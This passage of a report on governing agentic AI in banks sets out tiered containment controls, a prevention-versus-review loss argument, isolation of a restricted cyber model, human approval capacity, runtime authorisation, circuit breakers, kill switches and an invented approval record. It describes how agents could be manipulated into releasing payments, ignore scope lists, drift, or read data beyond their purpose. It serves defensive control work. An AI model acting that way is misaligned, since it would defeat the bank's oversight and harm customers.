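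No bank appears to have said publicly what it learned from the July incidents. JPMorgan Chase's response to the FSB discusses containment at length, but it is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI's announcement, so it is unlikely to be a reaction to that announcement.

### Preventive controls at four levels of risk

The OCC assigns no fixed controls to its four illustrative tiers, according to *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), so the table shows one possible arrangement. "S" marks an entry based on a published statement, and "I" marks an inference.

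| Control | Tier 4: Low (lowest-risk) | Tier 3: Moderate | Tier 2: High | Tier 1: Critical (highest-risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Employee's own login (I) | One identity per system (I) | One identity per agent, linked to whoever invoked it (S) | As Tier 2 (S), with credentials that expire after each task (I) |
| Least privilege | No direct action (S) | Read-only access (I) | Permissions for one task at a time (S) | As Tier 2, plus actions the agent can never take (S) |
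| Approved tools | Search and drafting (I) | Read-only tools (I) | Named tools in fixed versions (I) | As Tier 2 (I), with a check on each action before it takes effect (S) |
| Segmentation | Ordinary office network (I) | Ordinary office network (I) | Separation from systems the job does not need (S) | As Tier 2 (S), with one monitored route to the live system (I) |
| Outbound access | None unless the job needs it (S) | None unless the job needs it (S) | Necessary destinations only (S) | As Tier 2 (S), through a checkpoint the agent cannot alter (I) |
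| Test environment | Ordinary software testing (I) | Testing with masked data (I) | Isolated, with no live credentials (I) | As Tier 2, with a check of every outside route before each test (I) |
| Data boundary | No customer or financial data (S) | Data of limited sensitivity (S) | Records for the current case (I) | As Tier 2, with bulk reading blocked (I) |
| Transaction limits | No transactions (S) | No transactions without a person's decision (S) | Limits per item and per day (I) | As Tier 2, plus a total across all copies of the agent (I) |

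The "S" entries for Tiers 3 and 4 come from the OCC's profiles, except the one on outbound access, which follows the NCSC's general advice to organisations. In the upper two tiers, the permissions for single tasks come from Blake's description of Devspace, and the other "S" entries come from JPMorgan Chase. The bank refers to higher-risk or more autonomous agents rather than using the OCC's tiers, so matching its practices to a tier is an inference even where the practice itself has a source. The controls tighten most between Tier 3 and Tier 2 because that is where systems start to act directly.

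The hold-release agent, a Tier 1 system, would need everything in the last column. It would have its own login, the right to lift a hold but not to change a payee, and access to one customer's file at a time. A single daily limit would apply to the combined total for all copies of the agent.

### Why detection and reversal fall short

Banks are used to correcting errors after they find them and to holding capital against the losses that remain. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this approach fails when the harm is irreversible. Capital can cover a monetary loss but cannot undo the leak of a customer file. They also claim to prove that, under certain assumptions, no amount of detection or reversal can substitute for prevention.

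Nagaraj and Lee's proof divides the financial harm from one session of an agent's work into a recoverable part and an irreversible, catastrophic part. The bank has three kinds of control. Review detects or blocks harmful actions, reversal undoes them, and prevention makes a share *c* of the irreversible actions impossible. Enough review or reversal shrinks the recoverable part towards zero. Only prevention reduces the catastrophic part, to (1 − *c*) times its original size. Nagaraj and Lee assume this last step rather than derive it.

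The bank then sets a limit on its expected shortfall, in this case the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophic action in a session and θ the least that such an action can cost. Without prevention, however much the bank spends on review and reversal,

expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, *p* / 0.01)

When *p* is below 1%, catastrophes make up a fraction *p*/0.01 of the worst 1% of sessions. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, θ is $50,000 and *p* is about 0.59%, so catastrophes make up about 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, and the average loss across the worst 1% is at least about $29,500. The bank's limit is $2,500, so a design that relies only on review and reversal cannot meet it. The designer can establish this before building the agent.

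The simulated loss is even higher, at about $148,000, because a typical catastrophe costs well over the minimum. The cheapest acceptable design makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, even though prevention costs more per unit than either of the other controls. These figures, too, are only illustrative.

Because these catastrophes occur in fewer than 1% of sessions, a bank that looked only at the 99th percentile of losses could miss them, but expected shortfall includes them.

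### A payment held for approval

The proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens. That is true of a payment that leaves as soon as the agent sends it, since a reviewer who looks an hour later can only ask for the money back. If the payment system instead holds each payment the agent prepares until an employee approves it, the assumption is false, because review can stop the payment before it becomes irreversible.

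Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge the exception. If review blocks a catastrophic action with probability *q*, the minimum loss falls to (1 − *q*) times its earlier value, so review can partly replace prevention. By the same formula, reviewers would need to stop about 98.3% of the catastrophic payments to reduce the simulated average loss from $148,000 to $2,500, assuming they miss large and small payments equally often and the bank has no other losses. Reviewers who approve almost everything will not reach that rate. An attack that deceives the agent may also deceive a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary.

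The discount applies only to payments that pass through the hold. If reviewers stop 99% of catastrophic payments and none bypasses the hold, the average loss is about $1,500, which is within the limit. If 2% of those payments bypass the hold, perhaps through a shared login or an overlooked tool, the average rises to about $4,400. Better reviewers cannot solve this problem, because even perfect ones would leave an average loss of about $3,000.

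Approval therefore works only if preventive controls stop the agent from releasing the payment itself, approving it under someone else's identity or altering it after approval. With those protections, the held payment comes close to being a preventive control as Nagaraj and Lee use the term, since they include sending an irreversible action down a separate, non-agentic path with its own authorisation. They describe their result as a claim about how a particular system is built, which a bank has to defend case by case. Their result is a much stronger argument against approvals that come too late. If a payment goes out automatically after 30 minutes unless someone objects, reviewers may intercept very little on a busy day.

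Nagaraj and Lee also ran a simulation in which review could block some of the irreversible actions. More review reduced the rate of catastrophes, though not to zero. Increasing reversibility had no effect on the rate.

The bank may reasonably decide that a person need not approve every release by the hold-release agent. The agent removes the last check before the money leaves, so nobody can intercept a wrong release, but the $500 ceiling and the daily total rule out a catastrophic loss through that route. For corporate wires, however, a ceiling low enough to make errors tolerable would block most of the business, so an agent that handles them should prepare the payment and leave its release to someone else.

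### Isolating a restricted cyber model inside a bank

A bank that uses a restricted cyber model to find flaws in its own code needs these controls for a different reason, because it is asking the model to look for ways to break in. Outlook Business' *US Authorities Urge Wall Street Banks to Test Anthropic Mythos AI*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Bessent and Powell urged large banks to use Mythos Preview to probe their own systems. In May, the OCC recognised that banks can use AI to protect themselves against fraud and cyber threats, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

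JPMorgan Chase called its work with Mythos "a unique, early-stage opportunity" to evaluate tools for cyber defence, in a statement quoted in SFist's *Anthropic's New Model, Mythos, Is So Dangerous It Isn't Being Released* (2026). Regional banks have since gained access too. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Fifth Third received an invitation to the project in June.

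None of these statements explains how to isolate the model, and no bank appears to have published its arrangements. OSFI suggests access controls and limits on autonomous actions for AI in general, but its bulletin does not discuss a restricted model inside a bank. A bank therefore has to design its own controls from general security practice and the July incidents.

A bank could start by naming the people who may use the model and giving each an individual account. A security engineer who moves to another team should lose access the same day, and connecting the model to another agent should require a new approval. The list of users and purposes also has to match the supplier's terms. JPMorgan Chase's general principle that every agent needs an identifiable human owner applies here too. Preferably, the owner should not be someone who runs the tests.

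The model should work on a copy of the code in a separate environment that contains no customer data or working passwords and has no route to production systems. Complete isolation may be impossible because the model often runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and the bank's code has to reach it. The bank can allow only that connection and test from inside the environment before each run that all others are closed. Anthropic's experience also supports keeping a written list of the systems in scope and monitoring the logs in real time. AISI's finding suggests that a model may ignore such a list, so the list cannot replace closed connections.

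A model that tests a copy of the bank's systems may miss flaws that arise from how the live systems are configured and connected. Human testers could check the live systems for those flaws during quiet hours, so the bank would not have to extend the model's access.

The findings need protection too, since a list of unrepaired flaws in a bank's payment systems would be very useful to an attacker. A bank would normally show each engineer only the flaws assigned to them. But Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Mythos is expert at combining lower-risk vulnerabilities into a high-risk one. A small group therefore has to see the whole list to judge which combinations are dangerous. It can then assign each repair to an engineer with a deadline. Any working demonstration of an attack should stay in the test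 environment, and the bank should delete it after confirming the repair.

The number of findings may strain a bank. Reuters' sources described several hundred to thousands of low-to-moderate vulnerabilities, and said that banks were repairing some within days, where they might previously have waited weeks. This could mean taking systems offline more often. OSFI warns that frequent updates can increase the risk of outages, so the group that ranks the findings also has to decide which repairs can wait for proper testing.

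Large banks have been sharing their findings with smaller ones, which often lack the money or computing power to use Mythos themselves. This helps the smaller banks, but details of a flaw in widely used software could also help someone attack a bank that has not yet fixed it. Sharing the fix first and the details later would reduce that risk.

Examiners may also want to see the findings. A bank should ask them whether they will treat unrepaired flaws as highly sensitive under the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026), which the three US banking agencies issued that July. It should also ask whether they can inspect the list of flaws at the bank without taking a copy.

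## Human approval, monitoring and shutdown

An agent can still make mistakes within its job, such as lifting the wrong holds, even when its permissions and transactions are limited. To catch these mistakes, a bank depends on people to approve or watch the agent's actions and on software to monitor them. The bank also needs a way to stop the agent without cutting customers off from its services.

### Approving and watching

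The OCC (2026) lists human oversight under two pillars of its framework. It falls under control because a person may prevent a harmful action, and under oversight because someone has to be accountable for the system. A human-in-the-loop approves each action beforehand, while a human-on-the-loop monitors the system and needs the authority and practical ability to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster, the level of human involvement may depend on the use's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume.

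With an analyst in the loop, the hold-release agent reads the alert and the customer's file and recommends a release, but the payment system keeps the hold until the analyst approves. A wrong recommendation does little harm if she rejects it. With an analyst on the loop, the agent lifts the hold itself while she watches a list of recent releases and can pause the agent. By the time she spots a bad release, the money has probably gone, so pausing the agent mainly protects the customers whose payments come next. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) similarly notes that banks often cannot stop a scam once the customer has sent the money.

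A bank can give the analyst more time by delaying the action. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's main value in fraud prevention lies in detecting uncertainty early and slowing risky transactions, so that people have longer to judge them. The agent could schedule each release for 20 minutes later and let the analyst cancel it, provided she can keep up with the number of releases.

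The agent's decisions to keep a hold or release a payment can also have different oversight. Keeping a hold may embarrass a genuine customer at a shop till, but the bank can lift it an hour later. The bank may never recover a payment it wrongly released. The agent could therefore keep holds without approval but need approval to release larger payments. Someone would still monitor the holds for customers left waiting too long.

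In the OCC's illustrative tiers, the profile for Tier 3 (moderate risk) requires a human-in-the-loop, while the profile for the riskier Tier 2 has only a human-on-the-loop. This is probably because the profiles describe how much a system already does by itself, not how much oversight it should have. The OCC separately suggests more direct human oversight for higher-consequence uses. For the hold-release agent, which belongs in Tier 1 (the highest-risk tier), a sensible arrangement is for a person to approve releases that could cost the bank a lot and monitor small ones whose total the bank has capped.

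### What a reviewer needs

The OCC cautions against oversight that amounts to clicking a button. According to National Law Review, a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what the system does. Greenberg Traurig adds that high-volume approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene, may undermine oversight.

The analyst at the hypothetical bank needs to know how card fraud works and to see the transaction records themselves. If she sees only the agent's summary, she will tend to repeat its mistakes, because the summary leaves out whatever the agent overlooked. Her authority can also be weaker than it looks. If she can approve a release alone but needs a manager's signature to refuse one, she will probably approve more releases when she is busy.

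Even a reviewer with all of these can be deceived. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a 2024 case in Hong Kong in which an employee wired money to fraudsters who used deepfakes to pose as executives. A second source of information, such as a call to a number already on file, would help more there than a second person looking at the same screen.

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider retaining overall accountability more important than case-by-case review. A bank could do this by making a named manager answerable for everything the agent releases, including what nobody reviewed. That would give the manager a reason to check whether the reviews work, but it would not stop a bad payment.

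### How many cases people can judge

Suppose the bank moves from a trial with 20 releases a day to full use, in which 1,600 held payments reach the agent daily. An analyst who needs three minutes per case can judge 160 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing every case would take ten analysts, and a single analyst would have 18 seconds for each.

Ten analysts is the minimum. If breaks, meetings and awkward cases take up a fifth of the day, each analyst judges 128 cases and the bank needs 13 analysts. Payments also arrive unevenly. If half of them come in during two hours of the evening, the bank needs 20 analysts in those hours to keep up. With only ten, 400 customers would still be waiting at the end of the two hours.

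A bank that cannot hire so many people needs a rule for choosing which cases to review. One analyst could review a random tenth of the decisions. If the agent gets 1% of its cases wrong, it makes 16 errors a day. The sample would contain fewer than two of them on average, and none on about one day in five, so nine in ten errors would go through. Random sampling is much better at detecting a rise in the error rate than at catching individual errors. If the rate rose to 5%, the sample would contain about eight errors a day, and the analyst would probably notice on the first day.

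Sorting cases by possible loss protects more money. Suppose 1,200 of the payments are under $50. If the agent decides those on its own, losses stay below $60,000 a day even if every decision is wrong. Reviewing the other 400 takes 20 hours a day, which requires three analysts. The bank would still need to check a sample of the small payments, because fraudsters may discover the $50 limit and stay below it.

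Software teams face the same pressure. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reportedly found that output doubled among 802 developers working under an AI mandate, while the share of proposed code changes that teams accepted (the merge rate) and the share they later undid (the revert rate) stayed flat. This is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign of a surge in changes bad enough to undo, but it is poor evidence that anyone reviewed the extra code carefully. A reviewer who approves changes without reading them can also produce a steady merge rate. Reverts count only the faults that someone noticed and chose to undo, so they miss undiscovered security flaws. A flat revert rate also means that failures double when output does. If developers undo 2% of their changes, going from 1,000 changes to 2,000 raises the number undone from 20 to 40. A bank would find such failures harder to correct,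 because it cannot revert a payment the way a programmer reverts code.

Human review is also expensive. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a column by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service AI agent. The proportion will differ for other work, but, as the column argues, a bank should know what risk each checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does.

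A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch bad payments, because a very good agent and a very careless reviewer both produce one. A bank could instead plant known frauds among the agent's recommendations, using test records that cannot release real money. In the example by Nagaraj and Lee, reviewers had to stop about 98.3% of catastrophic payments. To show with 95% confidence that its reviewers meet that standard, a bank would need them to catch about 175 planted frauds without a miss.

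### Checking every step as the agent works

Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) propose in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* that software should check an agent's steps and call in a person when a check fails. They argue that people work too slowly to inspect everything an agent does, usually see only a compressed summary, and cannot reliably verify every step of a long task. The working paper, dated 13 April 2026 and posted on the research repository SSRN, includes worked illustrations of the design. Risk officers at several banks, including HSBC and Truist, commented on earlier versions, which suggests that practitioners take the design seriously, but the paper reports no test of whether it works.

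The basic unit is a *capability*, a component that can take only a stated set of actions. Its specification lists the tools and data it may use, the conditions it must meet, and the evidence a bank needs to validate and monitor it. A bank could validate a capability such as "retrieve a customer's records" once and reuse most of the evidence in other systems, with tighter thresholds for riskier uses. A new use would need more work if it gave the capability more authority or made failures harder to reverse.

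The framework treats a run as a sequence of states and actions. At each step the software records

(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

where *s*ₜ is the state before the step, *a*ₜ the action and *s*ₜ₊₁ the state afterwards. A state contains facts such as the sensitivity of the data and whether someone has approved the result. Before each action, a fixed rule compares the state with preset thresholds and returns 1 (proceed) or 0 (do not). The language model has no part in applying the rule, so it cannot talk its way past it. Szpruch and colleagues call this continuous authorisation, because the agent's authority comes under review at every step and not only when it logs in.

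The main example is an agent that drafts a credit memo. It retrieves a company's accounts, computes ratios, writes the memo and releases it. The software checks the order of these actions and blocks the release until a human has given authenticated approval. If a retrieved document contains a false statement that the credit committee has approved the loan, the release stays blocked, because text in a document cannot change the approval record. A separate calculator recomputes the ratios. It would catch an agent that had counted earnings twice and reported a coverage ratio of 2.82 instead of 1.82, an error that another language model might accept as plausible.

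The bank could require a recorded fraud check before the hold-release agent releases any payment, and a recorded approval as well for payments of $50 or more. The action log would record which version of each capability the agent used, which tools it called, who approved the release and what the agent tried to do but could not.

A run ends when the agent returns a verified result, escalates an answer it cannot confirm, or abstains because it found no answer within the step limit. The bank should count escalations and abstentions separately, because a rise in escalations may point to worsening data or a change in the model, while a rise in abstentions may mean that the cases have become harder or that the step limit is too low.

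An agent's behaviour can also change without breaking a rule. Suppose the hold-release agent consulted customers' travel records in 90% of cases in spring but only 60% in autumn. Each run may be permissible, yet the bank is no longer using the process it tested. Szpruch and colleagues call this *orchestration drift*. The controlled version of their credit-memo agent blocks unauthorised paths, but the agent can still drift among authorised ones. Their claim that this version prevents drift is therefore too strong, and the monitoring they propose elsewhere in the paper remains necessary.

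The design is most convincing for facts that software can establish exactly, such as whether an approval exists or an amount is below a limit. Some of its rules use scores between 0 and 1 for "alignment" with verified knowledge and for confidence in a result. Szpruch and colleagues reject language-model judges as the main control in high-consequence work. But they do not demonstrate a reliable way to produce these scores, and a fixed rule that uses bad scores will consistently give bad decisions.

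Szpruch and colleagues number their four tiers in the opposite order to the OCC's, so Tier 1 is the lowest-risk. In Tier 1, an agent can only read data, and people review its output before they act on it. In Tier 2, it may use approved tools, and anything it sends or changes outside the system goes through an approval gate. Tier 3 adds authorisation at each step and drift detection. In Tier 4, the agent can do nothing without explicit permission, and any violation stops it immediately. Tier 4 also requires rollback, but they reserve this tier for potentially irreversible actions, where restoring the bank's records may not recover the money.

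Capability Tiers and Containment Controls for Advanced AI in Financial Institutions requires that, from Tier 3 upwards, a bank no longer rely mainly on human review at the point of action. This seems to contradict the OCC's suggestion of more direct human oversight for higher-consequence uses, but the difference is smaller in practice because Tier 4 still separates approval from execution for critical actions and, where appropriate, requires two independent approvers. People would approve a few important actions, while software would check every action. The staffing figures for the hold-release agent support that division of work. According to The Business Times, Singapore's MAS has its own guidance, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework, on how to authorise and record agents' actions and escalate them to people.

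### A healthy system that does the wrong thing

Ordinary IT monitoring measures a system's availability, response time and technical errors. An agent that released stolen money quickly and without technical errors would score well on all of these measures, so a bank also has to monitor what the agent does. National Law Review reports that the OCC recognises this limitation of ordinary monitoring.

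A rate alarm alerts a person when the agent acts unusually often, and a circuit breaker automatically suspends a function when activity crosses a set threshold. Suppose the hold-release agent normally releases about 20 small payments every ten minutes, and an attack raises this to ten a minute. If the analyst takes 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, another 150 payments go out, worth up to $7,500. A breaker set at 40 releases in any ten minutes would stop the agent after about four minutes, with at most $2,000 released. These sums are small because of the $50 limit; with corporate wires of $50,000 each, they would be $7.5 million and $2 million.

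A circuit breaker can also stop legitimate transactions. Card payments may double on a holiday weekend, so the bank would need different thresholds for different days, or someone available to check the surge and restart the agent.

Neither device helps if the agent acts wrongly at its usual pace. A fraudster might find wording that gets the agent to release his payments while the total stays at 20 every ten minutes. The bank would then have to look at which payments the agent releases, how many go to unfamiliar merchants, and how many customers later report fraud. Those reports can take weeks because cardholders do not always read their statements, so the random sample may give an earlier warning. With wires, an agent could be right 99.9% of the time and still make one ruinous payment. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause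 material harm.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the service

A kill switch turns the whole agent off. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that it works only if a bank has clearly established who has the authority to use it, what conditions trigger that decision, and who must explain the failure to the regulator. It claims that few banks have settled all three for their highest-risk systems. An analyst on duty at 3 a.m. should be able to stop a payment agent without first finding an executive. Requiring a more senior person to approve the restart is reasonable, however, because someone first has to establish what went wrong.

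TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot, objects that a broad shutdown would also halt everything else on the same infrastructure. The article instead favors knowing which credentials and network paths an agent can use, and revoking its access to one system without affecting the rest. This is a good argument against a single switch for all of a bank's AI, but a weaker one against a switch for one agent, which would do much the same thing as revoking that agent's access.

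The bank can often stop only part of an agent's work. For example, the bank can remove the hold-release agent's power to lift holds but let it keep recommending releases, which analysts can approve until engineers find the fault. But if the agent is leaking customers' details, the bank has to shut it off completely. Either way, staff should check the last few cases before the stop, because the agent may have lifted a hold without recording it.

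Stopping the agent can interrupt a critical service. With the agent off, 1,600 held payments still arrive each day, and the three analysts can judge only 480 of them, so the backlog grows by 1,120 a day. Some of the held payments are legitimate, such as for a hotel or a prescription. Releasing everything would let these through, but it would also let through the fraudulent payments. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a kill switch exists only in theory if managers will not disable a failing system because critical processes would stop with it.

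A fallback process takes over while the agent is off. At the hypothetical bank, a simple program could release small payments to merchants the customer has used before and ask other customers to confirm their purchases by text message. Analysts would handle the rest, starting with the most urgent. Morrison Foerster reports that, for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would suspend a system, maintain the service and recover. A realistic test would involve turning the agent off on a working day, because a meeting about the plan would not reveal problems such as replacement staff having lost their logins.

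### Finding and compensating customers

Stopping an agent does not remedy the harm it has already caused customers. Legal 500 reports that after an AI "misfire", the OCC suggests a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person, and independently verify that this work is complete.

Complaints are a poor guide to who was affected. If 40 customers report wrong releases, the action log might show that the agent handled 260 other cases with the same faulty instructions, and the bank has to examine them all. Some customers may have lost money, others may have paid overdraft fees, and a few may have had their details exposed, so one standard refund would not be enough. Someone outside the unit that ran the agent should check the final list of affected customers, because that unit has an interest in keeping it short.

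### Oversight and shutdown at each tier

The basic forms of oversight for Tiers 2 to 4 in the table come from the OCC's illustrative profiles. The rest of the table is one possible arrangement, partly adapted from Szpruch and colleagues.

| OCC tier | Human oversight | Monitoring | Stopping the system | Fallback and remediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4: Low (lowest-risk) | Staff control every use | Basic usage logs | Withdraw access to the tool | Staff work without it and correct errors |
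| Tier 3: Moderate | A person approves before anything takes effect | Samples of outputs and of reviewers' decisions | Disable the tool | A manual process; a review of affected decisions |
| Tier 2: High | A person watches and can intervene; approval for actions that are hard to reverse | Full action logs, rate alarms and drift checks | Circuit breakers for each function; a kill switch with a named owner | A tested fallback; a written plan for finding and compensating customers |
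| Tier 1: Critical (highest-risk) | Approval for actions with large or irreversible losses; constant watching of the rest | As Tier 2, with a check before every action | As Tier 2, with an automatic stop after any violation and someone on call at all hours | A staffed and rehearsed fallback; independent verification of compensation |

A coding assistant in Tier 4 does not need a circuit breaker, because a programmer can ignore its suggestions. The hold-release agent needs everything in the Tier 1 row. Its three analysts could not clear the backlog alone if the agent stopped, so the bank would have to train people from another team and have them judge real cases every few months to stay in practice.

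## Who decides the tier and what the record contains

The card-payments unit would bear most of the cost of putting the hold-release agent in the highest-risk tier, including the rehearsed fallback and the staff on call at all hours. It would also normally propose the tier, because it knows the job best. The bank therefore needs people outside the unit who can refuse the proposal, and a record of what they knew if they accepted it.

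The OCC prescribes no approval procedure. In its June 2026 consultation report, the FSB offers twelve "sound practices" for financial institutions to choose from and states that they are not an international standard. A bank has to build its own procedure from guidance like this.

### From intake to the board

The table shows one possible procedure for the hypothetical bank.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who can refuse |
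|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The proposed job, base model and permissions | Leave to experiment in an isolated environment | The head of the unit; the risk function, if the board has forbidden the use |
| Inventory entry | Purpose statement, owner, supplier, permissions | A numbered entry, which the agent needs to get a login | The inventory team, if anything is missing |
| Proposed tier | Factor ratings and evidence | A tier and its required controls | The named owner, who can decline to sign |
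| Challenge | The proposal and independent test results | Agreement, or a different tier with reasons | The risk function |
| Approval | The whole file, including dissent | Approved limits and a review date | The approver for that tier |
| Exception | A missing control, a substitute and an end date | Permission that lapses on that date | An approver one level higher, or the board's risk committee for Tier 1 |
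| Internal audit | A sample of records and live systems | Findings and deadlines for repair | Nobody at this step; audit reports to the board |
| Board report | Tiers, refusals, exceptions and incidents | Changes to limits or resources | The board, which can forbid a use |

At intake, the unit should describe how much the bank would depend on the agent and how much harm the agent could do. The FSB treats these as separate questions, because an agent with an unimportant task may still have access to a lot of sensitive data. It also suggests approving a use in stages, with supervised experiments and a pilot before deployment. The bank can then refuse the use before staff have reorganised their work around the agent.

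The FSB reports that some large international banks keep a central inventory in dedicated software, which can track approvals and dependencies between models. Some banks that use less AI keep their inventory in spreadsheets. A spreadsheet can hold the same facts, but it cannot stop an unregistered agent from getting a login. Some banks also "certify" a reusable agent for work within defined boundaries. This saves effort, but a certificate for an agent that retrieves customer records does not determine the tier of a system that uses those records to release money.

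The FSB distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before any mitigation, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. If a bank sets the tier by residual risk, a control can lower the tier that required it, a weakness already seen with human reviewers. Setting the tier by inherent risk is safer, and the bank can then use residual risk to decide whether to approve the system at all. The bank still has to decide which limits count as part of the system. It can reasonably include a payment limit that the agent cannot change, but it should not include a reviewer's attention.

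The FSB asks for much the same independence, skill and authority in the challenge as the US model guidance does. Universal Owners Council, which also responded to the consultation, asks the FSB to distinguish the business owner, the operator, the independent validator and the approver. A small bank may have to give one person two of these roles, but the owner should never be the approver. IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, a vendor's proposal, notes that risk functions are starting to use agents themselves. Someone outside the risk function has to challenge those agents.

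The seniority of the approver can rise with the tier. At the hypothetical bank, a team manager approves Tier 4 systems, a division head approves Tier 3, the chief risk officer approves Tier 2 and an executive risk committee approves Tier 1. A senior committee may still fail to challenge proposals seriously. The American Banker opinion piece on model risk notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, and argues that such structures existed on paper but were not designed to challenge decisions rather than confirm them. A bank could count how often its committee refuses or changes a proposal, though a long run of approvals would be ambiguous, as it is for analysts.

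An exception lets an agent run temporarily without one of its required controls. People overlook dates in documents, so the bank could make the agent's login expire on the day the exception ends. Exceptions tend to become permanent through renewal. Requiring a more senior person to sign each renewal gives the owner a reason to put the control in place instead.

Internal audit should not approve tiers, because it would later have to audit its own decisions. According to The National Law Review, the OCC notes that consequential, rapidly changing or highly autonomous uses may warrant more frequent or more substantive audits.

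The FSB suggests that boards receive reports on high-risk uses, failures and audit findings. It adds that a board might prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. A broadly worded ban could stop the hold-release agent from releasing even a $10 payment by itself. The OCC does not imply that banks must add up their AI risk, so the board does not need a single total. But it needs to see refusals and overdue exceptions as well as the number of systems in each tier, because a count of four Tier 1 systems does not show whether ten belong in that tier.

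### A purpose statement that the bank can test

The OCC's framework begins with a system's purpose. Mayer Brown reports that, before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what the system is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, and when a person may need to review or suspend it. The bank may state these boundaries "in terms that can be tested" and may separate the actions a system can take alone from those that call for review, approval, abstention or escalation.

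"Helps analysts resolve held payments efficiently" would not meet this description, because no test could show that the agent had gone beyond it. The following is an invented statement for the hold-release agent.

| Part | Wording | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Lift holds on card payments under $50; lift holds on payments from $50 to $499.99 after an analyst's recorded approval | Submit payments of $49.99, $50 and $500, with and without approval |
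| Forbidden actions | Change a payee or an amount; act on wires; send messages to customers | Attempt each action with the agent's login |
| Who may invoke it | The card-fraud alert queue and named analysts; no other agent | Call it from another agent and from an unlisted login |
| Data access | The file of the customer whose payment is on hold, until the case closes | Request another customer's file during a case, and the same file afterwards |
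| Escalation | Pass the case to an analyst if records conflict, the file is missing or a message contains instructions to the agent | Run cases that contain each problem |

Suppose the agent is reviewing a $30 payment to an unfamiliar shop. It opens the files of three other customers who used the shop, finds no complaints and releases the payment, which turns out to be genuine. The purpose statement did not allow the agent to read those three files. Mayer Brown reports that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a "control failure" even when the result seems reasonable.

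The result was harmless partly by luck, since an agent that can open three other files can probably open 3,000. The bank also based its approval on tests of an agent that saw one file at a time, so those tests are weak evidence about the agent it is now running. If the bank investigated only bad outcomes, it would not discover the broken boundary until after a leak.

A strict rule could overwhelm the risk function with reports of trivial breaches. Mayer Brown suggests a compromise for supplier contracts, which is to limit remedies to material breaches but still have the supplier report actions outside its authority. The bank could do the same internally by logging all breaches and ranking them by seriousness. If comparing customers at the same shop improves decisions, the owner can apply to widen the purpose, and the bank can reassess the tier to include the wider data access.

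People can also use a system for something other than its intended purpose. *Model Overreach and Misuse*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, gives the example of staff using a model adapted for drafting marketing emails to produce legal advice or investment recommendations, without validating it for those uses. FINOS attributes this partly to the tendency to credit AI with human understanding. The OCC similarly notes that a use approved for internal research may warrant more review before it affects customers or decisions. At the hypothetical bank, if an analyst starts asking the payment-summary tool whether a customer deserves a refund, the bank has a new use to classify.

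Mayer Brown advises that if a supplier runs the agent, the contract and the inventory should describe the same permitted use, and the bank should treat each of the supplier's agents as a separate use case. Otherwise, the supplier could add an agent that the contract allows but the bank has never assessed.

### A specimen record

The record below is invented, including the model, the test results and the dates. It uses the OCC's illustrative tiers and the seven factors from Steptoe's summary of the framework.

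| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Hold-release agent, for held card payments under $500; inventory number FR-014 |
| Owner | Head of card payments |
| Base model | Larch 4.2, snapshot of 3 November 2026, with standard safeguards; the developer rates its cyber ability as high |
| Other versions | Instructions 17; tool list 5; payment-system rules 9 |
| Tier | Tier 1: Critical (highest-risk), both with and without the analysts' approvals |
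| Dissent | The head of card payments proposed Tier 2 because the bank caps unapproved releases at $40,000 a day. The risk function disagreed because the bank recovers little of the money and the agent decides most cases alone. |
| Approver | Executive risk committee, 30 November 2026; the head of card payments did not vote |
| Exception | The agent may run until 29 January 2027 without a successful fallback rehearsal. Until then, the daily cap is $20,000. |
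| Events that reopen the decision | A new model version, tool, data source or type of payment; a higher limit; any action outside the purpose statement; wrong releases above 2% in a weekly sample; the end of the exception |
| Next review | 31 May 2027, if nothing reopens the decision earlier |

The factor ratings come with the evidence for each.

| Factor | Rating | Invented evidence |
|---|---|---|
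| Consequence of the decision | High | A wrong release sends stolen money out of the bank |
| Reversibility | Low | The bank recovered 20% of the money from 250 wrong releases in the past year |
| Customer or financial impact | Moderate | Up to $40,000 a day without approval |
| Autonomy | High | The agent decides about 1,200 of 1,600 daily cases alone |
| Data sensitivity | High | It reads customers' files and transaction histories |
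| Explainability | Moderate | In 54 of 60 sampled cases, the records supported the reason the agent gave |
| Provenance | Moderate | An outside developer supplies the model and gives 30 days' notice of changes |

The last part lists the main controls and the proof that each one works.

| Required control | Invented proof |
|---|---|
| The payment system rejects releases of $50 or more without approval | It rejected all 500 attempts on 16 November |
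| One daily cap covers all copies of the agent | Five copies ran together on 17 November, and releases stopped at $39,980 |
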